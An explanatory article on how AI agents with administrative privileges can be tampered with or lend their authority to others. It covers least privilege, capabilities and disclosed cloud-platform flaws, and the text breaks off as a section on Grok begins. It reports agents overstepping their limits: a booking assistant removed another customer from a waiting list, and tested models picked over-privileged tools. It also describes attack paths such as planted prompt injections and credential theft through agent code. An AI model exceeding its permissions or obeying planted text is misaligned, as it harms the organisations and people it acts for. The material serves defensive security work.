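# Tampering with the code and data of AI agents that hold administrative privileges

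## What an AI agent is made of and what it is allowed to do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's wrong command may run before a person can review it, whereas a person still decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, handle purchasing and maintain computers. For some of this work, they grant agents administrative privileges, which let them change or delete almost anything in a system, including its accounts and security settings.

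Tampering with an agent means changing code, configuration or data that influences its behaviour, without the owner's agreement. The person tampering needs no administrative privileges, because the agent already has them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote this guidance. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe that in practice agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

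### One request, from words to action

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses an expense claim as its example. An employee asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and files the claim through the company's system. The system flags a hotel charge because it exceeds the nightly cap. Nothing the agent has read states the cap, so it stops and asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and the agent reads the policy, adjusts its plan and continues.

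A program called the harness runs a loop behind this exchange. On each turn it assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent memory, lists the usual contents: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and a record of every earlier action and result. Many products add notes from previous sessions. The model is a very large set of numbers, called trained weights, that turns the context into new text. If the new text names a tool and supplies the details it needs (here an amount, a vendor and a category), the harness checks the call against its settings and has the tool carry it out if they permit it. The harness then adds the result to the context and the loop starts again. A single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, according to *ToolMinimize* (2026), and each tool's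 operator is separate from the agent's operator.

In the design that *AgentSys* describes, each step adds to the model's context and removes nothing, so a sentence from the expense policy is still there when the model fills in the last form. The company's rules, the employee's request and the words on a hotel receipt all reach the model as text through the same channel. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction.

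### Who can change each part

Eight parts influenced the expense claim, and different people control them. The table's timings for instructions, settings and memory apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

| Part | Who can normally change it | When a change reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The model's developer; indirectly, people who write the material it learns from | With a new model version |
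| Standing instructions | The product's maker, the IT department, the project team, the user | Mostly at the start of the next session |
| Program code | The product's maker and the makers of the libraries and plugins it uses | With the next update |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | When the agent loads the tool |
| Settings | The IT department, the project team, the user | Mostly at once, even mid-session |
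| Memory | The user and the agent itself | At the start of the next session |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can write to the shared drive or publish a page the agent reads | When the agent opens the document |
| Tool results | The tool's operator and anyone whose data the tool returns | When the tool responds |

Several people can write an agent's standing instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that in Claude Code, an IT department can put an instruction file on every machine, a team can keep another with its shared code, and each user can add private ones. The program combines these files rather than letting one replace another, so a junior colleague who can edit the team's file writes into the same context as the IT department. If two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

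Settings follow a stricter order. In Anthropic's guide, the organisation's managed settings rank highest, followed by options for a single session, the user's own settings for the project, the team's shared settings, and the user's general settings. A value at a higher level overrides the same value below it. Claude Code merges most lists instead, including the lists of pre-approved actions, so each level can add an entry. Some settings that arrive with a shared project take effect only after the user marks its folder as trusted. A user who answers a permission question about a command with "Yes, and don't ask again" also adds a standing rule to the settings.

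The agent writes part of its own memory. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory store in which the host program adds entries at the user's request and the agent adds observations to keep for later. Claude Code takes notes automatically by default and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session. A note in the agent's own words may still be based on a document that somebody else wrote.

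Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because users seldom read them. Most agents now connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, whose developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) equates tools with running arbitrary code and treats their descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that the program running the agent might automatically approve a tool from a trusted server if it is labelled read-only, but ask for confirmation if it is labelled destructive. The supplier's label can therefore determine whether a person sees the action first. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents more often choose tools with persuasive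 descriptions.

In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish the trusted parts of an agent system, which the whole system's security depends on, from the untrusted parts, which the system should treat as suspect. The trusted parts are the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions, the software that executes tools, the credential store and the index of the company's own documents. The untrusted parts are user input, outside content and tool results. They also class the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output needs to be checked before it is run.

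### Permissions, credentials and accounts

Before it accepts a claim, the finance system in the expense example requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is making the request and what they may do. The agent can present the employee's credential or its own. To give an agent its own credential, the company usually creates a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* says that an application signed in as a service account can access everything that account may access. The sign-in does not limit the application to its current task. The finance system treats the agent as an ordinary user, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes definitions of a user that cover a process acting on a person's behalf.

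Permissions are the rules attached to the account. To file one employee's expenses, the agent needs to create claims in that employee's name and read one folder. Suppose the finance team then wants it to correct other people's claims, and an administrator lets the account edit all of them. Later the team asks it to register new staff and change their access rights, so the administrator also lets the account manage users. The agent now has administrative privileges in the finance system, even though the employee's request hasn't changed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and evaluates its permissions only once, at deployment.

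Security engineers have a long-standing rule against this, called least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its current task needs. The rule is harder to apply to agents. An administrator can list a payroll program's operations in advance because they are fixed, but the expense agent did not need the shared drive until the hotel charge failed. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it goes into service.

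### What an agent can do and what people have asked it to do

Permissions determine what an agent can do. Requests and standing instructions express what people want it to do, and they work through the model's reading of text. In Claude Code, instruction files shape the model's behaviour but do not enforce anything, as Anthropic's documentation states, while the program applies the settings whatever the model produces. An instruction not to send invitations without approval will usually work, but a setting that requires approval makes the program stop and wait. Anthropic lets users choose whether to always allow each action, require approval for it or block it, so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but need a person's consent to invite anyone.

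An agent with broader permissions than a request requires can take actions that no authorized person has requested. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group sends one message asking the agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request it.

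One reported incident shows that an AI agent can go beyond its user's request without anyone having tampered with it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. Someone who tampers with an agent can aim for the same result on purpose.

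### Who might tamper

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five classes of adversary. Sorted by what they can reach, these come down to three kinds of person.

An outsider who has no account in the company and cannot edit its files may only be able to supply text, by sending an email, publishing a web page or typing into a public chat window. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the person who wrote a malicious page need not be a user of the agent, since the agent's user may fetch the page without knowing what it contains. The agent receives such text as a retrieved document or a tool result.

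An insider with limited editing rights can directly change a team's instruction file, a shared setting, or a policy on the shared drive. This person cannot approve payments or delete logs, but may work alongside an agent that can. In the patching example, the insider needed only permission to send the agent a message. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include insiders who make honest mistakes, because a configuration error can bypass defences just as a deliberate change can.

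Suppliers provide the code, data or models that others use to build the agent. A supplier may never see the company's systems, yet can alter the parts that the company is least able to inspect, such as weights, program code and plugins. Suppliers of data matter because of data poisoning, which means planting false or malicious material in data that a model learns from or consults. A criminal who takes over an honest supplier's account has the same reach as a dishonest supplier. So does one who publishes a harmful tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls squatting. One agent may depend on many suppliers. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a program for running agents under fixed policies, notes that tools can come from local code, plugins, outside servers, packaged skills or other agents, each with a different provenance, or record of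 origin and changes.

### Four conditions for harm

Whichever of these people is at work, tampering leads to harm when four conditions hold together:

1. An outsider or a low-privileged insider can change something that steers the agent. A supplier counts as an outsider here.
2. The agent acts on the change.
3. The agent's permissions cover the harmful act.
4. Nothing outside the agent stops or reverses the act.

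In the expense example, a colleague with write access to the shared drive might raise the nightly hotel cap in the policy document. The agent reads the new cap and resubmits the claim based on it. Its account is allowed to file claims of that size. If nobody in finance checks the claim before it is paid, and nobody recovers the money later, the company loses money because of a policy change that its finance department never made.

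Each control breaks one of the conditions. If only the finance department can edit the policy, the colleague cannot change it. Training a model to treat a document's text as information, and never as an order, is an attempt to keep the agent from acting on planted instructions. If the service account cannot file claims above the real cap, the agent cannot carry out the harmful act, and a clerk who approves each payment can stop the act from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun reason similarly when they draw an attack as a chain of causes from the attacker's content to the damaged asset and mark the links that a defence could cut.

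How well a rule protects a company can depend on where the company puts it. Anthropic's post describes a hypothetical instruction to flag any expense over $100. In the agent's standing instructions, that rule helps only as long as the model follows it. The finance system could instead hold every claim over $100 until a person reviews it, and the rule would then apply even when an altered document has misled the model.

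## How an agent lends its authority to others

The third condition for harm is that the agent's permissions cover the harmful act. In the patching example, the insider lacked permission to delete firewall logs but did not need it, because the agent had it. Security engineers encountered this problem decades before language models existed. It got its name from a case involving a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run.

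### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the software architect Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which features of the programming language people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it update STAT, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

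The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler's licence covered the whole directory. The compiler wrote debugging text over the bills, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could not be limited to writing in the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not block output to every file in SYSX either, because some people had legitimate access to files there. Banning the name BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

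The compiler's code was correct until the engineers granted the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An administrator who widens the permissions of an agent's service account takes the same risk, because a previously harmless request may now do damage even though the agent's code has not changed.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's "two masters". The customer lent it some authority by running it, and Tymshare gave it more through the licence. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define a deputy as a program that manages authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has tricked into using its own authority for a person who lacks it.

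The trick works because the authority is ambient, meaning that a program uses it without having to specify it. Miller and colleagues compare this to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. Many service accounts work this way, so the agent's call is treated the same no matter whose words prompted it.

### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems decide who may open a file by consulting an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a list of the people or programs with permission to use an object. When a program asks for an object by name, the system checks whether the program is on the list. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the file name, but the compiler used permission granted by the company. The system correctly checked the compiler's rights but never checked the customer's.

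A capability combines an object's name with permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the named object. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for a file instead of typing the file's name. The customer has no capability for BILL, so cannot direct the compiler to it. The compiler holds a separate capability for STAT and uses it only to record statistics.

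Tymshare's engineers first tried a smaller repair. They added a command that let the compiler "switch hats" and open a file explicitly on either the customer's authority or its own. This would have stopped the original error. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access, so the engineers had to keep adding to the mechanism.

Capabilities let a programmer avoid the error but don't prevent it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a program that tries every key it holds on a locked door until one fits. The keys are separate, but the program doesn't keep track of what each one is for.

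### Where an agent differs from a compiler

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a company blog post, argues that AI agents will multiply confusable deputies and that capabilities are the remedy. That is right for some attacks on agents, but the comparison with Hardy's compiler fails for others.

Hardy's compiler took its instructions from the customer who ran it, and the only confusion was over whose authority applied to a file name. An AI agent reads everything as text, so it may also misidentify who is giving the instructions.

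Suppose a colleague asks the expense agent to save a summary in the payroll folder, which the agent can open but the colleague cannot. This is the same problem as in Hardy's case. If the colleague has to supply a capability for the folder, the request fails because the colleague doesn't have one.

Now suppose a stranger has planted text in a hotel receipt, and the agent follows it and files a false claim in the employee's name. Capabilities do not prevent this, because the employee gave the agent a capability to file claims in that name. They still limit the harm, because the planted text cannot make the agent alter another person's claims or delete an account unless the employee's request came with a capability for those acts.

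Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove a version of this limit for a small model programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They count a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected memory cell, the attacker cannot affect the cell's final value or could have written that value there directly.

Suppose an attacker can write to cell A but not to cell B, and a trusted program copies A into B. Whatever value the attacker puts in A ends up in B. The attacker controls B's value without being able to write to B, so B fails both tests. Capabilities do not prevent this, because the trusted program properly holds the capability for B and the attacker never has to name B. Rajani and colleagues compare it to an attack on a database through a web server. They also show that the program need not copy anything from the attacker,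 as long as the attacker's input determines which of two values the program writes.

Capabilities alone would stop all such attacks if trusted code never held a capability for anything an attacker wanted to change. Rajani and colleagues also prove this, but concede that the restriction rules out almost every practical program. It would, for example, prevent an expense agent from filing claims.

Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks writes of low-trust values to protected places. In its full form, which also tracks influence on the program's choices, this prevents every confused deputy attack in their model. However, it needs exceptions. For example, a compiler's bill should depend on the size of the customer's program, so a programmer has to mark that influence as deliberate. Almost everything an agent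 writes depends on text that somebody else supplied, so its designers would have to judge many more exceptions.

Capabilities also have to be kept separate from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues explain that a system can confine capabilities if it controls their transfer separately from that of data. A password or token in an agent's context is plain-text data, so the model can copy it into any message it writes.

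### Counting what a credential permits

Capabilities deal with whose authority a program uses, while least privilege limits how much authority it has. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

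Tymshare's compiler needed to write to only one file in the SYSX directory, STAT, but its licence let it write to every file there. A licence for STAT alone would have protected the billing data. It would not have prevented the confusion, because a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and made the compiler overwrite the statistics. Hardy gives this warning to anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities.

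One way to measure excess permission is to count the action-resource pairs that the credential allows. For each type of resource, the count is the number of permitted actions multiplied by the number of resources. The invented figures below describe an expense agent at a company with 400 employees and 300 shared folders.

| Resources | Actions the credential allows | Pairs at the start | Pairs after removing unneeded actions | Pairs after limiting it to one claim |
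|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 employees' claim files | Read, add, edit, approve, delete | 2,000 | 400 | 1 |
| 400 user accounts | View, change rights, disable | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 shared folders | Read, write, delete | 900 | 300 | 1 |
| Total | | 4,100 | 700 | 2 |

To file one claim, the agent has to add it to one employee's file and read the folder with the expense policy, which requires 2 of its 4,100 action-resource pairs. An administrator who removes every action the agent never uses cuts the total by 83 percent, but anyone who misleads the agent can still have it file a false claim for any of the 400 employees or read any of the 300 folders. If the administrator also limits the resources, a misled agent can file a false claim only in one person's name and read only one policy document.

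The second cut is harder. Miller and colleagues observe that systems based on access lists assign permissions to broad identities such as user accounts, because somebody has to keep the lists up to date. They knew of none that treated each running program as a separate user. An agent that handles all 400 employees' claims through one service account therefore always needs permissions for all of them. To get down to two pairs, the company has to issue a new credential for each claim.

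Some pairs also matter more than others. Suppose the administrator leaves the agent one extra permission, to change the rights of its own account. The count rises from two to three, but the agent could use that third pair to restore the other 4,097. An organisation should look for such pairs before counting pairs at all.

A count for one agent also leaves out the other agents around it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for this reason. In the invented company, a second agent might pay every small claim automatically. The expense agent cannot pay anyone, but if it files a small false claim, the second agent will pay it. Parisel's method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the arrow only if the distance between the permissions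 involved, measured across the organisation and weighted by sensitivity, passes a threshold that the company chooses. The company then reviews the combined permissions of all the agents connected by arrows. Parisel acknowledges that the method shows where influence is possible but does not establish that one agent could really control another.

### Permissions that nobody chose

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to start from no access and add permissions as needed. Two large cloud companies have shipped agent services with broader default permissions than this advice allows.

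*Double Agents*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. When a customer deployed an agent there, Google attached a service account with default permissions to it. In a controlled test, the researchers deployed a malicious agent and obtained that account's credentials. These credentials let them read all the data in the customer project's cloud storage and download restricted software images from a Google-owned project.

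Some access was still blocked. The access settings nominally covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but those services required a further permission that Google did not grant by default. The researchers also found the name of a restricted Google storage area but could not open it.

Unit 42 reported the findings to Google, which revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. Google now recommends that customers replace the default account with one of their own, limited to what the agent needs. Google also confirmed that the default account cannot alter Google's production software images. Changing those images would have put other customers at risk. The researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves, so their test shows how much a corrupted agent could have reached if the customer had never checked its permissions, but provides little evidence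 of how easily an outsider could corrupt a legitimate agent.

In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published a related finding about Bedrock AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that the researcher Sergio Garcia found a flaw in the platform's developer kit that let crafted input run commands in the agent's sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what the agent can reach. If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, which is a set of AWS permissions with temporary credentials, the commands could obtain those credentials and do whatever the role allowed.

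AWS released a fix in April, Garcia found a way around it, and AWS released another in July. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) covers the first flaw and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) covers the second. In both bulletins, AWS tells customers to install the corrected version. In the second, it adds that anyone who cannot do so should keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the affected function. This is hard to do with an agent, because a model generates most of the input to its tools.

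The flaw was the same for every customer, but the possible loss depended on the role each had attached. A customer who had attached an administrator's role could have lost control of the whole AWS account, while one who had attached no role had no role credentials to lose. A narrow role would have limited the damage even while the first fix was failing.

In October, the research group Zenity Labs described a broader case on the same platform. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a person who could chat with one public agent was able to obtain credentials that reached every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored keys. AWS has since narrowed the default role but does not consider the finding a vulnerability. On 2 December, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported that AWS had previewed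 separate identities for individual agents, which would let customers set each agent's permissions.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents with more permissions than they need avoid using the extra ones. The study contains 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including databases, healthcare and computer infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent has a task and six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Any one of the six can complete the task. To look up a calendar entry, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the user's entire workspace, including emails and files.

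Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient. During the test, the researchers made narrow tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. An agent had up to five turns. It failed the scenario if it used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models failed more than 30 percent of the scenarios. Two small models had the highest failure rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9 percent and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that gave them administrator-level access or skipped a safety check. They were least likely to choose tools that extended an action to more users or systems than the task involved.

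The temporary faults made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a broad tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. A company that tested this model only without such faults would have missed about nine-tenths of its failures. Connections often fail in real systems, and the researchers found some of the highest rates of broad tool use in infrastructure work, where agents are also likely to hold administrative privileges.

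Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was an existing training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut the harmfulness score of the small model Ministral-8B from 67.4 to 10.5 percent, but the model's use of over-privileged tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness also dropped sharply, while over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Recognising a harmful request seems to be a separate skill from choosing a tool with no more privileges than a harmless request needs.

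The second remedy was a rule in the agent's standing instructions to prefer narrow tools, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same permission level before moving up. The rule reduced the problem, but less so once narrow tools began to fail.

The third was training aimed at the problem itself. The researchers showed three small Qwen models worked examples of the right choice, then let them practise in simulation, where success with narrow tools earned the highest reward and using a broad tool without first trying a narrow one brought the heaviest penalty. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent. A model half that size ended at 39.7 percent, and a version of the smaller model trained to reason at length ended at 18.9 percent. All three kept at least 95 percent of their earlier scores on tests of general ability.

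These results come from simulated tools and short tasks, and the researchers did not try the training on any large model. Even after the best remedy, Qwen3-8B used excessive permissions in more than a quarter of the scenarios. An agent cannot use a tool it does not have, so an administrator who withholds the broad tools brings that figure to zero for any model.

### The case for broad permissions

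Withholding tools makes an agent less useful, so many companies grant broad permissions. Nobody knew that the expense agent would need the shared drive until the hotel charge failed. An agent that stops at every such point saves its user little time. Hardy's experience partly supports this objection. Whenever Tymshare tightened its rules for opening files, legitimate programs broke, and the rules grew until a single decision involved fourteen logical operators. The study by Yang and colleagues does not establish how often agents need broad tools in real work, because the researchers built every scenario so that a narrow tool would be enough.

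The objection is stronger for the permissions an agent needs over time than for those it needs at any one moment. Suppose each of the invented company's 400 employees files one claim a month. Over the month the agent uses 401 pairs, one for each employee's file and one for the policy folder. If it gets a new credential for each claim, it never holds more than two pairs at once, so someone who misleads it during a claim can reach only the claimant's file and the policy folder.

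Somebody then has to decide what each task requires. If the agent's own model decides, text planted in a document can influence the decision. In Anthropic's version of the expense example, the employee decided, which required one interruption. Parisel lists research systems, such as Progent and MiniScope, that aim to automatically enforce narrow permissions on an agent's tool calls.

Some jobs require broad permissions. An agent that installs security patches across a company must be able to replace system files on every machine. Patching does not require the right to delete firewall logs, so the company can remove that right, and if it had, the insider's message would have failed. But the power to replace system files is enough to disable every machine, and the company cannot remove it without giving up automated patching. To protect against misuse of that power, the company needs checks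 outside the agent that can stop a bad patch or restore the machines afterwards.

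## Small changes to an agent's own code and settings

A developer who maintains the expense agent's standing instructions but has no account in the finance system meets the first condition for harm without breaking into anything.

A short edit can have a large effect on an agent. An altered agent usually keeps working, so the change is harder to notice than a one-character error that crashes an ordinary program. Changing a few words can alter the expense agent's goal, so that it approves hotel charges above the cap instead of flagging them. A few words can also switch it from a tool that queues claims for a clerk to one that pays them at once, or change the service account it uses. The program applies these lines to every claim, so at the invented company, an edit made on the first of the month affects 400 claims by the end of the month.

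A change to the identity an agent uses is especially hard to spot, because the agent keeps doing the same work. Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants, had a flaw that allowed such a change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, reports that developers with permission to edit an agent's webhooks (its connections to outside services) could make those webhooks use the credentials of a Google-managed service account. This extended the developers' access from one agent to the whole project, Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025. The security company Tenable found a similar problem, in which users who could edit an agent's tools could run cloud programs that they had no explicit permission to run.

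### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In 2019, an edit at OpenAI reversed the goal of a language model in training, although nobody intended any harm. The researchers were training GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. As Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain, paid labellers compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to earn a higher reward, which the researchers defined as

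R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The rest of the formula is a penalty for drifting away from normal text. π is the continuation's probability under the model in training, and ρ is its probability under the original model. If training has made a continuation much more likely, the ratio is large and the reward falls. β sets the weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues print samples from a run without the penalty, in which the model produced strings of repeated and half-formed words.

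One of the researchers' refactors, a rewrite of code that is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged, then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If the whole formula changes sign, it becomes −r + β log (π/ρ). The model now gains by writing what the labellers dislike, but it also gains by drifting away from normal text, so it should end in gibberish. The same bug, however, also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper does not print the faulty formula, but its description fits a penalty that changed sign twice, once by itself and once with everything else. The two reversals cancel:

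R(x, y) = −r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The invented figures below show what each version rewards.

| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Correct reward | Whole reward reversed | Reward with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent and offensive | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

The highest reward goes to the cheerful text under the correct formula, to gibberish when the whole reward changes sign, and to fluent, offensive text with the bug.

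The labellers' instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it. The reversed reward therefore favoured such text, and the model quickly learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening was. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong.

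The part of the formula that kept the text readable still worked, which made the result worse than a complete failure, because gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to anyone. This accident is evidence of how much one edit can change, but not of how attacks happen, because no outsider was involved and the model could only write text.

### One editing permission in Dialogflow CX

*Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by the data security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX that let a person who could edit one chatbot take control of others. Developers in Dialogflow CX write playbooks, which set out how an agent should conduct a conversation. A playbook can include Code Blocks, which contain the developer's own code and run during the conversation. Adding them required only the permission to update playbooks, which an administrator could limit to a single agent.

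The limit did not hold because all the agents in a project that used Code Blocks shared one runtime, the environment in which their code runs. Google managed this runtime, and customers could not inspect or control it. Varonis found no restrictions on what a Code Block could do there. In a test confined to its own cloud environment, Varonis used a Code Block in one agent to replace a system file that handled the Code Blocks of every agent in the project.

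Whoever controlled that file could read each conversation, including what users had typed earlier, and send it to an outside server. They could also choose the agent's replies. Varonis gives the example of a fake request to log in again, which would have appeared to come from the company's chatbot and collected the customer's password. Dialogflow agents serve banks and healthcare providers, so the conversations might have included payment details or medical information.

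Two other weaknesses made the flaw worse. The runtime had unrestricted internet access, so data could leave through it even if the customer had set up Google's controls against such transfers. The runtime also exposed credentials for one of Google's own service accounts, although that account had few privileges.

The attacker would have left few traces. After replacing the file, they could restore the original Code Block, and the console where developers manage their agents would look normal. Google's logging service did not record the replacement. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not have stopped the altered code, which ran regardless of how the model interpreted the conversation.

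The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* points out that only a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account would have had the editing permission the attack required. At a large company with many chatbot developers, that is still a sizeable group.

Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June, and Varonis published its report on 7 July. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson says that the company has "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers need not take any action. Varonis also knows of no attack before the fix, but says that it and Google recommend checking for suspicious playbook updates, including past ones.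 The check is worth making because the logs would not have recorded the central step of an attack, which makes the lack of known victims weaker evidence that there were none.

eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* found neither an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities nor a separate Google advisory, so the technical account rests on Varonis. A related flaw does have an entry. Lutra Security's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026) reproduces it: a user with certain roles could import a specially made playbook and potentially take over the whole project. Google patched that flaw on 15 March 2026. The entry rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10.

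### When the vendor sees no flaw

Google responded differently to a finding about Vertex AI, the platform on which Unit 42 later tested its own malicious agent. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways for a user with few permissions to obtain the credentials of a "service agent", which is a service account that Google creates and manages, not an AI agent.

The first concerns Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' agents. Shparaga and Hasson, of the security company XM Cyber, acted as a user with permission to update an existing agent. They hid their own code in a currency conversion tool. When someone's request caused the agent to call the tool, the code ran and obtained the service agent's credentials. These gave access to all chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the contents of storage buckets. Permission to update an agent does not formally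 include any of this access.

The other route required no edit and went through Ray, a library that Vertex AI customers can run to spread AI computing work across many machines. A user with the read-only role "Viewer" could open a command window with full control of the main machine of a Ray cluster. From there the user could obtain another service agent's credentials and both read and write the project's stored data.

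Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Shparaga and Hasson therefore advised customers to restrict the right to update agents and to check who held the Viewer role.

Google's position on Agent Engine has some logic, because anyone who can rewrite an agent's tools can decide what the agent does with its credentials, and no patch can change this while the agent keeps both. But an administrator who grants permission to update one agent may not realise that it includes reading everybody's chats. Replacing the default account with a narrower one, as Google now recommends, reduces the access that someone with this permission can gain. Rogue Agent is different because a right over one agent gave power over others, which no customer could have meant to grant. Google's defence does not work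 for Ray either, because nobody expects a read-only role to come with full control of a machine.

### Three changes to Grok

The cases at Google come from researchers' tests. Three changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reached the public in 2025. Grok replies automatically to posts on Musk's social network X, so a change to its instructions soon affects what it posts publicly. Grok had no administrative privileges in any of these incidents, and the harm came from what it wrote.

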